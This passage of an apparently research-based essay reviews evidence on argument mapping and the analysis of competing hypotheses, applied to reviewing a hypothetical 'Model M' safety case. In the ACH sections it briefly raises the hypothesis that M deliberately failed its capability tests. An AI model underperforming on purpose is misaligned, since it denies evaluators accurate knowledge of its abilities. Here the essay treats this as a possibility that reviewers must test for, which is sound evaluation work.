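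In a 2006 blog post, van Gelder complained that other universities kept testing the Melbourne method, called "lots of argument mapping practice" (LAMP), without its most important ingredient, which was lots of practice. A study that kept the maps but dropped most of the practice had not tested the method. Van Gelder predicted that students who practised a negligible amount would make negligible gains.

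This is a fair defence of the course, because a disappointing result from a few hours of mapping doesn't refute a claim about a whole semester of it. But the same defence makes the course's success weak evidence for maps themselves. Van Gelder believes that an hour of practice with maps is worth more than an hour with prose. A test of that would give two randomly chosen groups the same amount of practice and feedback, one with maps and one without. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had run a large trial of this kind.

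In a smaller comparison in Dwyer's thesis, one group took a six-week critical-thinking course that used maps, another took a course that used indented outlines, and a third took no course. Both trained groups did better at inductive reasoning than the untrained one. An outline shows the same hierarchy as a map without boxes and arrows, so this result gives little reason to think the boxes and arrows are essential.

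Van Gelder's reply suggests that a map alone would not help a safety reviewer much. He says maps do very little without practice, and a reviewer who is handed a map has not had the semester of practice.

### What happens when people are handed a map?

Dwyer also ran four experiments on first-year psychology students in Galway. In three of them, students read a finished argument as a map or as text. In the largest of these, 400 students had ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think. They then handed it back and filled in missing reasons and objections from memory. When the argument contained 30 claims, readers of the text averaged 6.4 out of 28 and readers of a colour map averaged 7.9. When it contained 50 claims, the averages were 2.8 and 5.1.

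The students also took a comprehension test, in which they judged whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the conclusion. Maps display this kind of relation, but map readers did no better than text readers. Every group averaged between 6.4 and 7.3, and guessing would have produced 6. A second experiment, with 131 students, again found better recall with maps and no difference in comprehension. In a third, with material on the causes of aggression, map readers remembered more immediately afterwards, but a week later their lead was no longer statistically significant.

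In the remaining experiment, 136 students worked on a text by filling in the blanks in a map, filling in the blanks in an outline, or writing a summary. The map group then recalled an average of 9.4 points out of 24, compared with 7.8 for the outline group and 4.8 for the summary group. The difference between maps and outlines was not significant, and Dwyer concludes that the hierarchy may matter more than the spatial layout.

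Recall tests are a poor measure of how well people review, since reviewers can keep the document in front of them. The comprehension result is more worrying, but those students had also handed back their maps before answering, and had spent their ten minutes preparing for a memory test. Dwyer suggests that novices may need training before a map helps them see how claims relate.

Cullen and Sharma came closer to measuring how people evaluate an argument. In an online pilot study, they asked Americans to read an argument for building a wall along the border with Mexico, either as prose or as a map with the same content. Among those who read the prose, opponents of the wall thought the argument much less intelligent than supporters did. Among those who read the map, earlier views did not predict ratings. Opponents rated the argument considerably higher as a map than as prose (d = 0.63), and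 they also moved slightly further towards supporting the wall.

Cullen and Sharma interpret this as a reduction in confirmation bias, and they may be right. But the study had no independent measure of the argument's quality, so the map could have made opponents fairer or only more lenient. More lenient readers would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real flaws. A developer whose reviewers start out sceptical might prefer a format that makes them more lenient.

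Cullen and Sharma also checked whether people were simply impressed by diagrams. They shuffled the claims in the map without regard to logic, so that it looked similar but no longer contained an argument. Opponents and supporters of the wall disagreed about this version much as they had about the prose, which suggests that the real map's effect came from its structure. But although every step in the jumbled map was in effect broken, its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the prose. Supporters gave it an average intelligence rating of 4.8 and opponents 3.6. The readers were members of the public whom nobody had asked to look for errors, but the result still isn't reassuring.

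The person who draws a map can also influence how others read it. *Show me your opinion* (2016) studied how people interpret other people's argument diagrams. Participants did best with text and graphic cues together, but the graphic cues alone also seemed very important to their understanding. If Model M's safety team draws the failed projects and the engineers' survey as two separate reasons, readers will probably take them as independent support, even if the engineers formed their opinions by watching those same ten projects fail.

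### Would an expert reviewer benefit?

The evidence has grown in recent years but is not much stronger. *Charting the field* (2025), a review in *Frontiers in Education*, covers 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which generally lack random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The most common measures were achievement tests, student-drawn maps, and essays. The review does not list finding errors in someone else's argument as an outcome, though some of the achievement tests probably include questions about it. It calls for large randomized trials, ten years after van Gelder pointed out that there were none.

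The Princeton results are the best of the course evidence, but they don't transfer easily to a reviewer who is given a map. The students took the law-school test in ordinary prose, without maps, so they could apply whatever they had learned to unmapped text. This supports training reviewers in argument analysis, perhaps by having them draw maps, but not asking developers for diagrams. The effect size of 0.7 shouldn't be used to estimate how much a diagram would help its reader.

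Experts may also gain either less or more from mapping than first-year students do. People who read safety arguments for a living have already had a lot of practice, so they may have less to gain. But van Gelder observes that even philosophers can find it surprisingly hard to map a short text, so professional experience may not remove the difficulty. *Charting the field* also cites evidence that maps can add to the mental load on novices, who struggle to organize and link claims. Experts might avoid that extra load, and they are better able to judge a weak step once a map has drawn their attention to it.

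On this evidence, a developer's map would probably help an expert a little in finding flaws that appear as a missing link or a mismatch between two boxes. Like the Model M tree, it would not reveal false figures or overlooked routes to harm.

Reviewers might do better to map the developer's prose themselves before looking at any diagram that came with it. They would then have to supply the unstated premises, and they could ask about any differences between the two maps. But mapping takes time. Princeton students spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets that involved mapping excerpts from papers, and a risk report can be far longer than an excerpt. Apparently nobody has tested whether reviewers find more flaws this way than by rereading the prose for the same number of hours.

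## How does the analysis of competing hypotheses work, and is its scoring sound?

People who map an argument can easily overlook rival explanations of the evidence. In the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), they list the rivals at the start, score each item of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The matrix is a sensible way to lay out a problem, but the scoring rule can favour the less likely hypothesis even when every entry is right.

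### Where the method came from

Richards Heuer, a methodology specialist at the CIA, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in the mid- to late 1970s, according to *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005). His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects the articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986 and includes a chapter on ACH. The National Academies describe ACH as perhaps the best-known structured technique in intelligence work.

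Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. But the same evidence often supports other answers too. For example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness, because many illnesses cause fever. Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" when it helps tell the hypotheses apart.

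ACH therefore aims to make analysts consider alternatives to their favourite hypothesis. It also aims to make them focus more on evidence against a hypothesis than on evidence for it, since anyone can compile a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis.

### The steps and the score

Heuer divides the method into eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds. Keep any that nobody has disproved, even if nothing supports them yet.
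2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and mark whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
4. Delete evidence that does not discriminate between the hypotheses, and reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary.
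5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Test how sensitive the ranking is to a few critical items, in case one of them is wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Say in advance which future events would change the conclusion.

Heuer illustrates the method with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement fits every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another, so the analyst can delete it. Iraq is more likely to increase the frequency of radio broadcasts to its agents if it is planning to retaliate, so the analyst keeps this evidence.

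Analysts usually leave the arithmetic to software. *ACH0* (Heuer, Good and colleagues, 2004) describes an early program that gives a hypothesis one point for each inconsistent item of evidence and two for each very inconsistent one. It doubles the points for evidence of high weight and halves them for low weight. Consistent items add no points, and the program ranks the hypothesis with the lowest total first.

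### A matrix that picks the wrong hypothesis

Suppose Model M's testers want to know why it failed its ten week-long projects. H1 is that M lacks the capability. H2 is that M has it but the test elicited it poorly. The testers have three further items of evidence and, unlike real testers, know how probable each one is under each hypothesis. They mark an item as inconsistent with a hypothesis if its probability under that hypothesis is below 0.5.

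| Evidence | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | Inconsistent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| M beat its predecessor on short coding tasks | 0.45 | 0.55 | H1 |
| M's attempts at the same project varied widely in quality | 0.45 | 0.55 | H1 |
| M failed all ten projects again in a retest with tools and better prompts | 0.90 | 0.05 | H2 |

H1 has two marks against it and H2 has one, so the count favours H2.

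The probabilities favour H1. If the three items are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of the separate probabilities:

- H1: 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.90 ≈ 0.182
- H2: 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.015

The evidence is about 12 times as likely under H1 as under H2. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio, so a tester who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give H1 a probability of about 92 per cent.

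The count goes wrong because it gives strong and weak items the same weight. The failed retest is 18 times as likely under H1 as under H2, while each of the other items is only 1.2 times as likely under H2 as under H1. It would take 16 of these weak items to outweigh the retest, but in the count, two are enough.

If the testers score the retest as very inconsistent with H2, H2 gets two points and ties with H1. Heuer and colleagues also offer a formula that multiplies instead of adding, with a factor of 0.85 for an inconsistent item and 0.85² for a very inconsistent one. This also gives a tie, because both hypotheses end up with 0.85². H1 wins only if the testers also give the retest a high weight, and even then the multiplying formula puts H1 at 58 per cent. Besides, the weight is supposed to reflect the quality of the evidence, such as whether its source is reliable, and the retest could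 distinguish far better between the hypotheses without being any more reliable than the other two items.

Whether a weak item of evidence matters depends on how many others there are, and ACH has no rule for deciding this. A defender of ACH could argue that careful testers would have deleted the two weak rows at step 4, leaving one mark against H2 and the right answer. But 20 independent items as weak as these would together favour H2 by about 55 to 1, enough to outweigh the retest and make H2 about three times as likely as H1, so deleting them would give the wrong answer.

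### Other objections to the scoring

Ignoring supportive evidence makes sense when one observation can refute a hypothesis, as a black swan refutes "all swans are white". Heuer appeals to this principle of scientific method, although he accepts that it does not fully apply to intuitive judgment. Few claims about a particular country or AI model can be refuted this way, and neither H1 nor H2 makes any of the three items impossible. When evidence only changes probabilities, it can favour one hypothesis without being inconsistent with either. For example, an item with a probability of 0.95 under H1 and 0.55 under H2 favours H1 by almost two to one, but it gets no marks in the testers' matrix.

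The total also depends on how the analyst divides up the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that ACH offers no guidance on this or on how to handle items that depend on each other. The testers entered the retest as one row, but they could have entered each failed project separately. H2 would then have ten marks against it instead of one, and H1 would win easily on the same evidence. Ten rows could exaggerate the evidence, since a single badly installed tool might have caused all ten failures. Heuer and colleagues state that their formulas assume independent items, but Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH users have tended to treat even perfectly correlated items as independent.

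The score leaves out prior probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, note that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. Suppose M's predecessor often finished week-long projects, so the testers initially thought H2 was 20 times as likely as H1. Evidence that favours H1 by 12 to 1 would still leave H2 ahead, at about 62 per cent. The count would then pick the right hypothesis, but only by luck. The testers could add the predecessor's record as another row, but that row would count for only a point or two.

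The meaning of "consistent" is unclear. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that some analysts will read it as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, some as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and others as a feeling that the two match. Pope and Jøsang repeat an example in which analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and infer that the country is probably enriching uranium. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so a country with an oil industry may well have some even if it isn't enriching uranium. An analyst who marks krypton as "consistent with enrichment" may never ask how likely krypton would be without enrichment.

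Organizations also differ in how they interpret the method. According to Dhami and colleagues, analysts following a British defence manual score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, from 0 for under 10 per cent to 4 for over 75 per cent, and add up the scores. Unlike Heuer's rule, this one counts supportive evidence, and it would put H1 first in the Model M matrix.

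Finally, a ranking makes sense only if the hypotheses exclude each other. If the testers had worded H2 as "the test was bad", both hypotheses could have been true, because a bad test can also be given to a model that lacks the capability. The list should also be complete, but it leaves out H3, that M has the capability and failed on purpose. M would probably have failed the retest under H3 too, so the retest result, which did most to distinguish H1 from H2, hardly distinguishes H1 from H3. The 92 per cent figure for H1 holds only if H3 is false.

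### Does the total matter?

Heuer anticipated some of these objections. He calls the ranking rough, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a plus or minus cannot express degrees of inconsistency. He tells analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also suggests that they can replace the marks with numbers by asking how probable each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule requires that probability, so an analyst who did this could do the calculation properly.

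On this view, the matrix is meant to organize thinking and leave a record that others can check. Heuer and colleagues describe ACH as "at best a guide to thinking" and argue that analysts seldom have the information needed for a full probability calculation. The record can also help people see where they disagree. If one tester thinks the failed retest is very inconsistent with H2 and another thinks it is consistent, they can examine whether the new prompts were really better instead of arguing about M in general.

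This defence supports the matrix well but the total only weakly. Analysts could leave the total out if it isn't supposed to settle anything. But Dhami and colleagues, whose instructions were based on the current version of ACH, told analysts in their experiment to add up the inconsistent ratings and rank the hypotheses by the result.

Heuer tells analysts who disagree with their own matrix that they must have left out something that influences their thinking, and should go back and add it. This makes the matrix a more accurate record of what they believe, but it also lets a biased analyst keep adding rows until the matrix supports the hypothesis they already preferred. An outsider may then mistake the matrix for an independent test of that belief.

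Pope and Jøsang try to repair the scoring while keeping Heuer's general approach. In their version, analysts estimate how common each hypothesis and item of evidence is. For most evidence, they also judge how likely it would be if each hypothesis were true and if it were false. Software then calculates which items help distinguish between the hypotheses and how likely each hypothesis is. This method accounts for prior probabilities and supportive evidence, which the original scoring neglects, but analysts must make many more judgments and can no longer do the analysis with pen and paper.

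### What would the method ask of a safety reviewer?

A reviewer of the Model M argument could draw the matrix without adding up the scores. The company's central claim is that M cannot complete a week-long project. The reviewer would treat this claim as one possible explanation of the test results and list others, such as a poor test, deliberate failure by M, or a mistake in marking its work.

The reviewer would then go along each row and ask how likely that item of the company's evidence would be under each explanation. Ten failures in a plain chat window are about what one would expect under all of them, so the company's main evidence does little to support its claim over the others. A reviewer who asked only whether the failures were consistent with the claim would have missed this.

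ACH also gives reviewers a way to question statements that begin "there is no evidence that". Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence agencies had reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. Heuer suggests that analysts ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the hypothesis were true. If Model M's company wrote that it had no evidence of deliberate failure, the reviewer could ask what the testers had looked at. Testers who had seen only the final scores would have had no such evidence, whether or not the model had failed deliberately.

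Step 6 would direct the reviewer to the items the conclusion depends on. Heuer recommends going back to original sources for these, such as the engineers' survey forms. He also suggests noting how easily someone could conceal or fake an item and who might have an incentive to do so. Both are reasonable to check when the document's author wants to use the model.

The method fits a whole safety argument less well. A matrix connects evidence directly to hypotheses, without the layers of intermediate claims in a safety case, so a reviewer would need a separate matrix for each important claim. Like a map, a matrix also wouldn't reveal an overlooked route to harm, such as M leaking documents. Heuer cites research showing that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He recommends having people with different backgrounds brainstorm together, which a review team could do without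 a matrix.

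## What happened when the analysis of competing hypotheses was tested?

In most experiments, ACH has not made people's conclusions more accurate or less biased, though it seems to help them see which evidence is useful. However, in one small study, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people who had never worked in intelligence. Users also liked ACH software in several trials, but those trials lacked the comparison needed to show that the method works.

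Part of the disagreement arises because experimenters define confirmation bias differently. Some use it to mean rating new evidence in favour of a hypothesis one already prefers. Others mean counting the evidence that supports a hypothesis and ignoring the evidence against it, which people can do without preferring any hypothesis at the start.

### The battleship study

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), from the American research organization MITRE, reports the first experiment on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. In it, 24 employees of a large research company judged why a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa had exploded in 1989. The three hypotheses were that a sailor rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction caused a spark, and that the gun captain planted an incendiary device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds,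 and after each round they divided 100 points among the hypotheses according to how likely they thought each was.

Half of the participants worked through an ACH tutorial and then rated each item of evidence against each hypothesis as they read it. The others read the evidence and filled in the matrix at the end. Cheikes and colleagues then correlated people's confidence in a hypothesis after one round with their ratings of the next round's evidence for it. A positive correlation suggests that people's beliefs influenced their ratings.

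Both groups showed this bias. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Half of the participants had worked as intelligence analysts, and ACH made no significant difference for them either (0.30 with it, 0.18 without). Among the 12 participants who had not worked as analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it.

That difference is very large, but it comes from comparing seven people with five, and nobody had planned to split the sample by experience. The significance test treated each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The people without ACH also rated the evidence after seeing all of it. Cheikes and colleagues checked whether this delay mattered, but only among the experienced analysts, so it could still explain part of the difference among the others.

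ACH also made people's misreadings more balanced. Participants sometimes treated an item as relevant to a hypothesis when the experimenters had judged it irrelevant. Those without ACH took such items as support 61 times out of 78, compared with 53 out of 101 for ACH users. But those without ACH did this for hypotheses they doubted as well as for those they favoured, so they had a general tendency to see support.

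The study can't show whether ACH leads to better conclusions, because investigators never established what caused the explosion. An earlier experiment by Folker, which Cheikes and colleagues describe, used two problems with correct answers, and ACH helped intelligence analysts solve only one of them.

Lehner and colleagues published the battleship experiment again in a journal in 2008, and later articles often cite that version. The two papers should count as one study. Even if its result for beginners is real, it gives little reason to expect ACH to help experienced reviewers, who are more like the participants who didn't benefit.

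### Fifty British analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested ACH on a problem with a right answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, to use ACH or to work however they liked. The ACH group had just had half a day's training in the method, and the others received theirs after the experiment.

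The analysts read about an invented region with four tribes, the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, and had to judge which one a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (its base rate) and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. They also knew what percentage of each tribe had each characteristic. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he is Conda, 31 per cent Dengo, 15 per cent Bango and 8 per cent Acanda.

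Dhami and colleagues later examined the same analysts' written working to see what they had actually done. The table combines figures from both papers. Where it covers fewer than 25 analysts, the others' answers did not allow the check.

| | Told to use ACH | Free to use any method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well facts distinguished between tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
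| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

ACH did part of what Heuer wanted. Analysts who used it looked at more of the evidence and thought harder about which facts mattered. Mandel and colleagues also asked both groups to rate how useful each fact was, and compared the ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other group, by far the biggest difference in the experiment.

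But this didn't help the ACH group find the right tribe. In the other group, analysts who rated the facts well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but the ACH group showed almost no such relationship. Mandel and colleagues speculate that ACH makes people examine each item of evidence carefully but gives them a poor rule for combining the items. This explanation fits the flaws in the scoring.

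These results do not establish Mandel and colleagues' conclusion that ACH can make intelligence assessments worse. The difference in average error was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from the ACH group being 2 points more accurate to 11 points less accurate, so the experiment makes a large benefit unlikely but does not prove harm. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted everyone's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, the gap shrank to about 1 point, so the ACH group's larger error came mostly from giving probabilities that were too high overall.

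Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have been off by 13.5 points on average, far less than the typical analyst in either group. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the answers contained very little information about which tribes were more likely, and that this made it harder to detect a difference between the groups.

A defender of ACH could also say that the experiment hardly tested the method, because most of the ACH group didn't follow it. Only 5 of the 25 analysts in that group relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the method requires, while 19 counted evidence both for and against. Only one applied the scoring rule consistently across the evidence. Fourteen of the untrained analysts also drew an ACH-style matrix unprompted, so the two groups' methods were more alike than their instructions.

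Following the rule faithfully would probably not have helped much. Suppose an analyst marks a fact as inconsistent with a tribe if it is true of fewer than half of the tribe's members. The Conda, Bango and Acanda get five marks each and the Dengo get seven, so the most likely tribe ties with the least likely one and the second most likely comes last. If the analyst deletes the two facts that count against every tribe, the three-way tie remains. It breaks in favour of the Conda only if the analyst also gives double marks to facts that are true of a tenth of a tribe or less. In the experiment itself, 20 of the 25 ACH users ended up with at least one tie.

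Low compliance also matters in itself, because an organization benefits from a method only if its staff use it. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Trent and colleagues in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

### Vaguer evidence and a larger sample

The test problem included exact percentages from a perfectly truthful prisoner, which intelligence analysts seldom get. Mandel and colleagues accept this, but see no reason why ACH should work better on a less clear problem when it failed on an easier one. Their argument isn't conclusive, because people may not need much help organizing a dozen clear facts but may need more when the evidence is less clear.

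Karvetski and Mandel therefore ran an online experiment with less precise evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. In one case, a background check found the suspect was "likely" a street artist. An informant of unknown reliability agreed, but a completely reliable informant said the suspect was a gang member. Participants had already assigned a probability to each of these descriptions, so Karvetski and Mandel could calculate what each person should conclude from their own assumptions.

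People using ACH came no closer to the answer implied by their own assumptions than people using no set method. Across both groups, participants favoured the hypothesis that their own assumptions made more likely in only 65 per cent of cases. The six cases formed three pairs, with the same evidence pointing the other way in the second case of each pair, so a consistent person would reverse the probabilities. ACH users missed this standard by an average of 22 percentage points and the others by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance.

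ACH users also gave too much weight to worthless evidence. Claims from sources they considered no more reliable than a coin toss still shifted their ratings about a third as much as claims from sources they considered certain to be right. The other group never filled in a matrix, so we can't tell whether they made the same mistake.

These participants were not analysts, and their introduction to ACH was a single slide. But they used an online form that took them through the ratings and had them add up the inconsistency scores, steps that many of the British analysts skipped. Poor training could explain the disappointing result in this experiment, and skipped steps could explain it in the one with the British analysts, but neither problem explains both results.

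*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) describes a third experiment, which compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. Mock analysts judged probabilities before and after using ACH. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, ACH made their probabilities less coherent and not significantly more accurate than a control group's. ACH users also became more likely to treat two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence when the experimenters made the correlation more obvious.

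Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence analysts, using a scenario based on intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. The experiment had only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it is weak evidence on its own that ACH has no effect, but it is more persuasive when considered with the other experiments.

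### Law students and a suspect

Criminal investigators and judges also have to consider explanations other than the suspect's guilt. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case in which the main suspect seemed guilty. Some had learned about ACH, and the rest had received general information about biases. The students then chose which of 24 questions to investigate. Some questions could strengthen the case against the suspect, and others could weaken it.

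Both groups chose more questions that could help clear the suspect and rated the exonerating evidence as more important. They gave similar estimates of the likelihood of guilt, both before and after seeing the new evidence. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

The students showed so little bias that ACH had little to correct. The comparison group had also been warned about bias, which may have reduced it. Bias may be a bigger problem in real courts. *Facilitating falsification in legal decision-making*, a thesis that included experiments with law students, found that judges understand the need to look for evidence against a theory but struggle to do so.

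### Does the matrix help on its own?

All these experiments tested ACH as a whole, including the training, the steps and the scoring. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested the layout separately. They randomly assigned 161 students and staff at a British university to read the same information in one of three forms. The first group read an ACH matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The second group read the matrix turned on its side, with a row for each hypothesis. The third group read a paragraph about each hypothesis. All three versions already stated whether each item of evidence was consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and nobody had to follow ACH's steps.

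The experimenters chose the evidence so that the hypothesis people picked would show how they had used it. Anyone who counted only consistent evidence would choose hypothesis A, while anyone who also considered inconsistent evidence would choose B. Most readers of the ACH matrix and most readers of the text chose A, but most readers of the sideways matrix chose B. The overall difference between layouts was statistically significant.

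The sideways matrix may have helped because it put all the evidence about a hypothesis on one line. Each line of the ACH matrix instead compares one item of evidence with every hypothesis, so readers have to keep several running totals. That layout suits Heuer's aim of making people ask which hypotheses each item helps distinguish, but it makes the evidence harder to add up.

None of the layouts made people noticeably better at taking the credibility of evidence into account. In another pair of tasks, the experimenters changed how credible the evidence was, so that a careful reader should switch from one hypothesis to the other. Of the people who initially chose the expected hypothesis, 75 to 78 per cent switched, whatever the layout.

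This experiment is unusually relevant to reviewers because it gave people a finished document and changed only how it was presented. It suggests that the orientation of a matrix matters, and that an ACH matrix may be no better than prose. But the main result depends on one problem with two hypotheses, and the participants were mostly students of first-year age. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone redesigns a form because of it.

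### Do analysts have the bias in the first place?

The same paper reports a second study, in which 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked with ACH-style matrices. Two-thirds of them weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis. About 19 per cent counted only supporting evidence, and 15 per cent counted only the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH recommends. Only nine people were in this last group, and a third of them changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with nearly everyone who weighed both kinds of evidence.

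Dhami and colleagues argue that analysts therefore don't fit the picture that inspired ACH. Their argument is convincing about how analysts count evidence, but the Dutch analysts had no favourite hypothesis to defend. Someone who has a favourite can count evidence on both sides and still be too hard on the evidence against it.

An older experiment found just that. In 1989, Tolcott and colleagues asked US Army intelligence analysts to predict where an enemy would attack, then gave them more reports in three rounds. According to Cheikes and colleagues, the analysts usually recognized when evidence contradicted their prediction, but gave it less weight than supporting evidence. Their confidence tended to rise whichever prediction they had started with, even though each round contained equal numbers of reports for the two most likely routes.

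A safety reviewer could easily be in a similar position. Someone who has already decided that Model M is harmless might accept that six "no" answers out of 13 in the survey of engineers count against the company, and then give the survey little weight. The Dutch study doesn't rule this out. The battleship study measured a tendency much closer to this one, and found that ACH did not reduce it among experienced analysts.

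### Software and groups

The most favourable reports come from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which developed software for ACH. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) concludes that ACH and CACHE, a collaborative version, can support intelligence work and reduce confirmation bias.

In PARC's first evaluation, 25 students in an intelligence class at the Naval Postgraduate School used the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on two cases, 12 with software and 13 on paper. The groups considered similar numbers of hypotheses and items of evidence, but the software users reported a lower workload (3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.1). Both groups said that ACH would improve their reports at work. Since everyone used ACH, the study shows only that the software made the method less tiring.

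A companion study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did include work without ACH. Six naval reservists solved one problem in their usual way and a second with ACH software. They explored more hypotheses with the software and were keen to use ACH in future. But they all used the software second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Dhami and colleagues summarize two studies of 27 junior engineers, in which those using ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than those using other techniques.

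In PARC's test of CACHE, groups of three students shared evidence and matrices online. The evidence favoured one hypothesis at first but was balanced overall. Groups whose members started with different beliefs showed less confirmation bias than groups whose members agreed. People working alone did about as well as the mixed groups, and Pirolli suspects that the effort of collaborating through new software cancelled out the benefits of working together.

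These results are tentative because there were only nine groups. They also can't show that ACH reduced the bias, because everyone used it. Dhami and colleagues note that some bias remained in every group. The finding about who was in the groups may be more useful. If it holds up, the person choosing a review team for Model M should include people who initially disagree about whether it is dangerous. This would take little effort and would not require a matrix.

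Other researchers have changed the method. In 2015, Murukannaiah and colleagues added argument templates and critical questions to ACH and tested this version on 20 students. By Dhami and colleagues' account, these students stated their assumptions more explicitly than those using ordinary ACH, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. This helps authors, and it might also give later readers more to check. However, the experiment didn't show that the students' conclusions were more accurate. More recently, Stromer-Galley and colleagues built parts of ACH into a web application that leaves analysts freer to work in their own way. Good results with such a tool would not be evidence for the original matrix or its scoring.

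### What did make the judgments more accurate?

Mandel and colleagues got much larger improvements by adjusting the British analysts' answers afterwards. The four probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, because the captured man belonged to exactly one tribe. If an analyst gave 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total was 20 points too high. Taking 5 points off each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25 per cent, the closest set of probabilities that adds up correctly. This correction reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead reduced it to 13.

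They then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which brought the error down to 9 points, 61 per cent lower than at the start. Averaging the answers of three analysts achieved most of this reduction. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent did not help.

Some of the improvement came from averaging itself. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by about as much, because the extreme answers cancel out and the averages move towards 25 per cent for each tribe, which is more accurate than most analysts' answers. But the average of all 50 analysts was more accurate still, and larger groups were also better at putting the tribes in the right order, which did not happen with random numbers. The analysts must have known something collectively that was hard to see in their individual answers.

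These results come from one problem with a single set of right answers, so the size of the improvement may not apply elsewhere. Evidence from real intelligence work is less clear. Mandel and colleagues cite a study by Stastny and Lehner in which analysts forecast more accurately in a prediction market, which combined their estimates, than by conventional analysis. Mandel (2019) later examined that claim and advised readers to be "somewhat skeptical" of it, despite having recommended that intelligence agencies look into such methods.

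A different kind of structure has also shown promise. Karvetski and Mandel describe a 2015 experiment in which intelligence analysts learned to draw trees that divide an imaginary population into groups and subgroups. The share of analysts who always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53 per cent before the training to 83 per cent afterwards. Practice may have contributed, because the analysts took similar tests before and after and there was no separate control group. Still, these trees show people how to combine base rates with other evidence, which ACH does not.

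A team reviewing Model M could easily use averaging. Each reviewer would privately estimate the chance that M can complete a week-long project, and someone would average the estimates before the discussion began. If one reviewer said 5 per cent and another said 60, the team would know they had a disagreement to investigate. But averaging can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If nobody noticed that M had no tools in the test, the average would be too low.

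### How much of this applies to a reviewer?

Some of this evidence applies quite directly to reviewing safety arguments. A reviewer who asks whether ten failed projects show that M is incapable is judging hypotheses from evidence, as the British analysts did. The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognizing which facts were useful, which gives some support for drawing the matrix without adding up the scores. But the experimenters did not tell any group to work that way.

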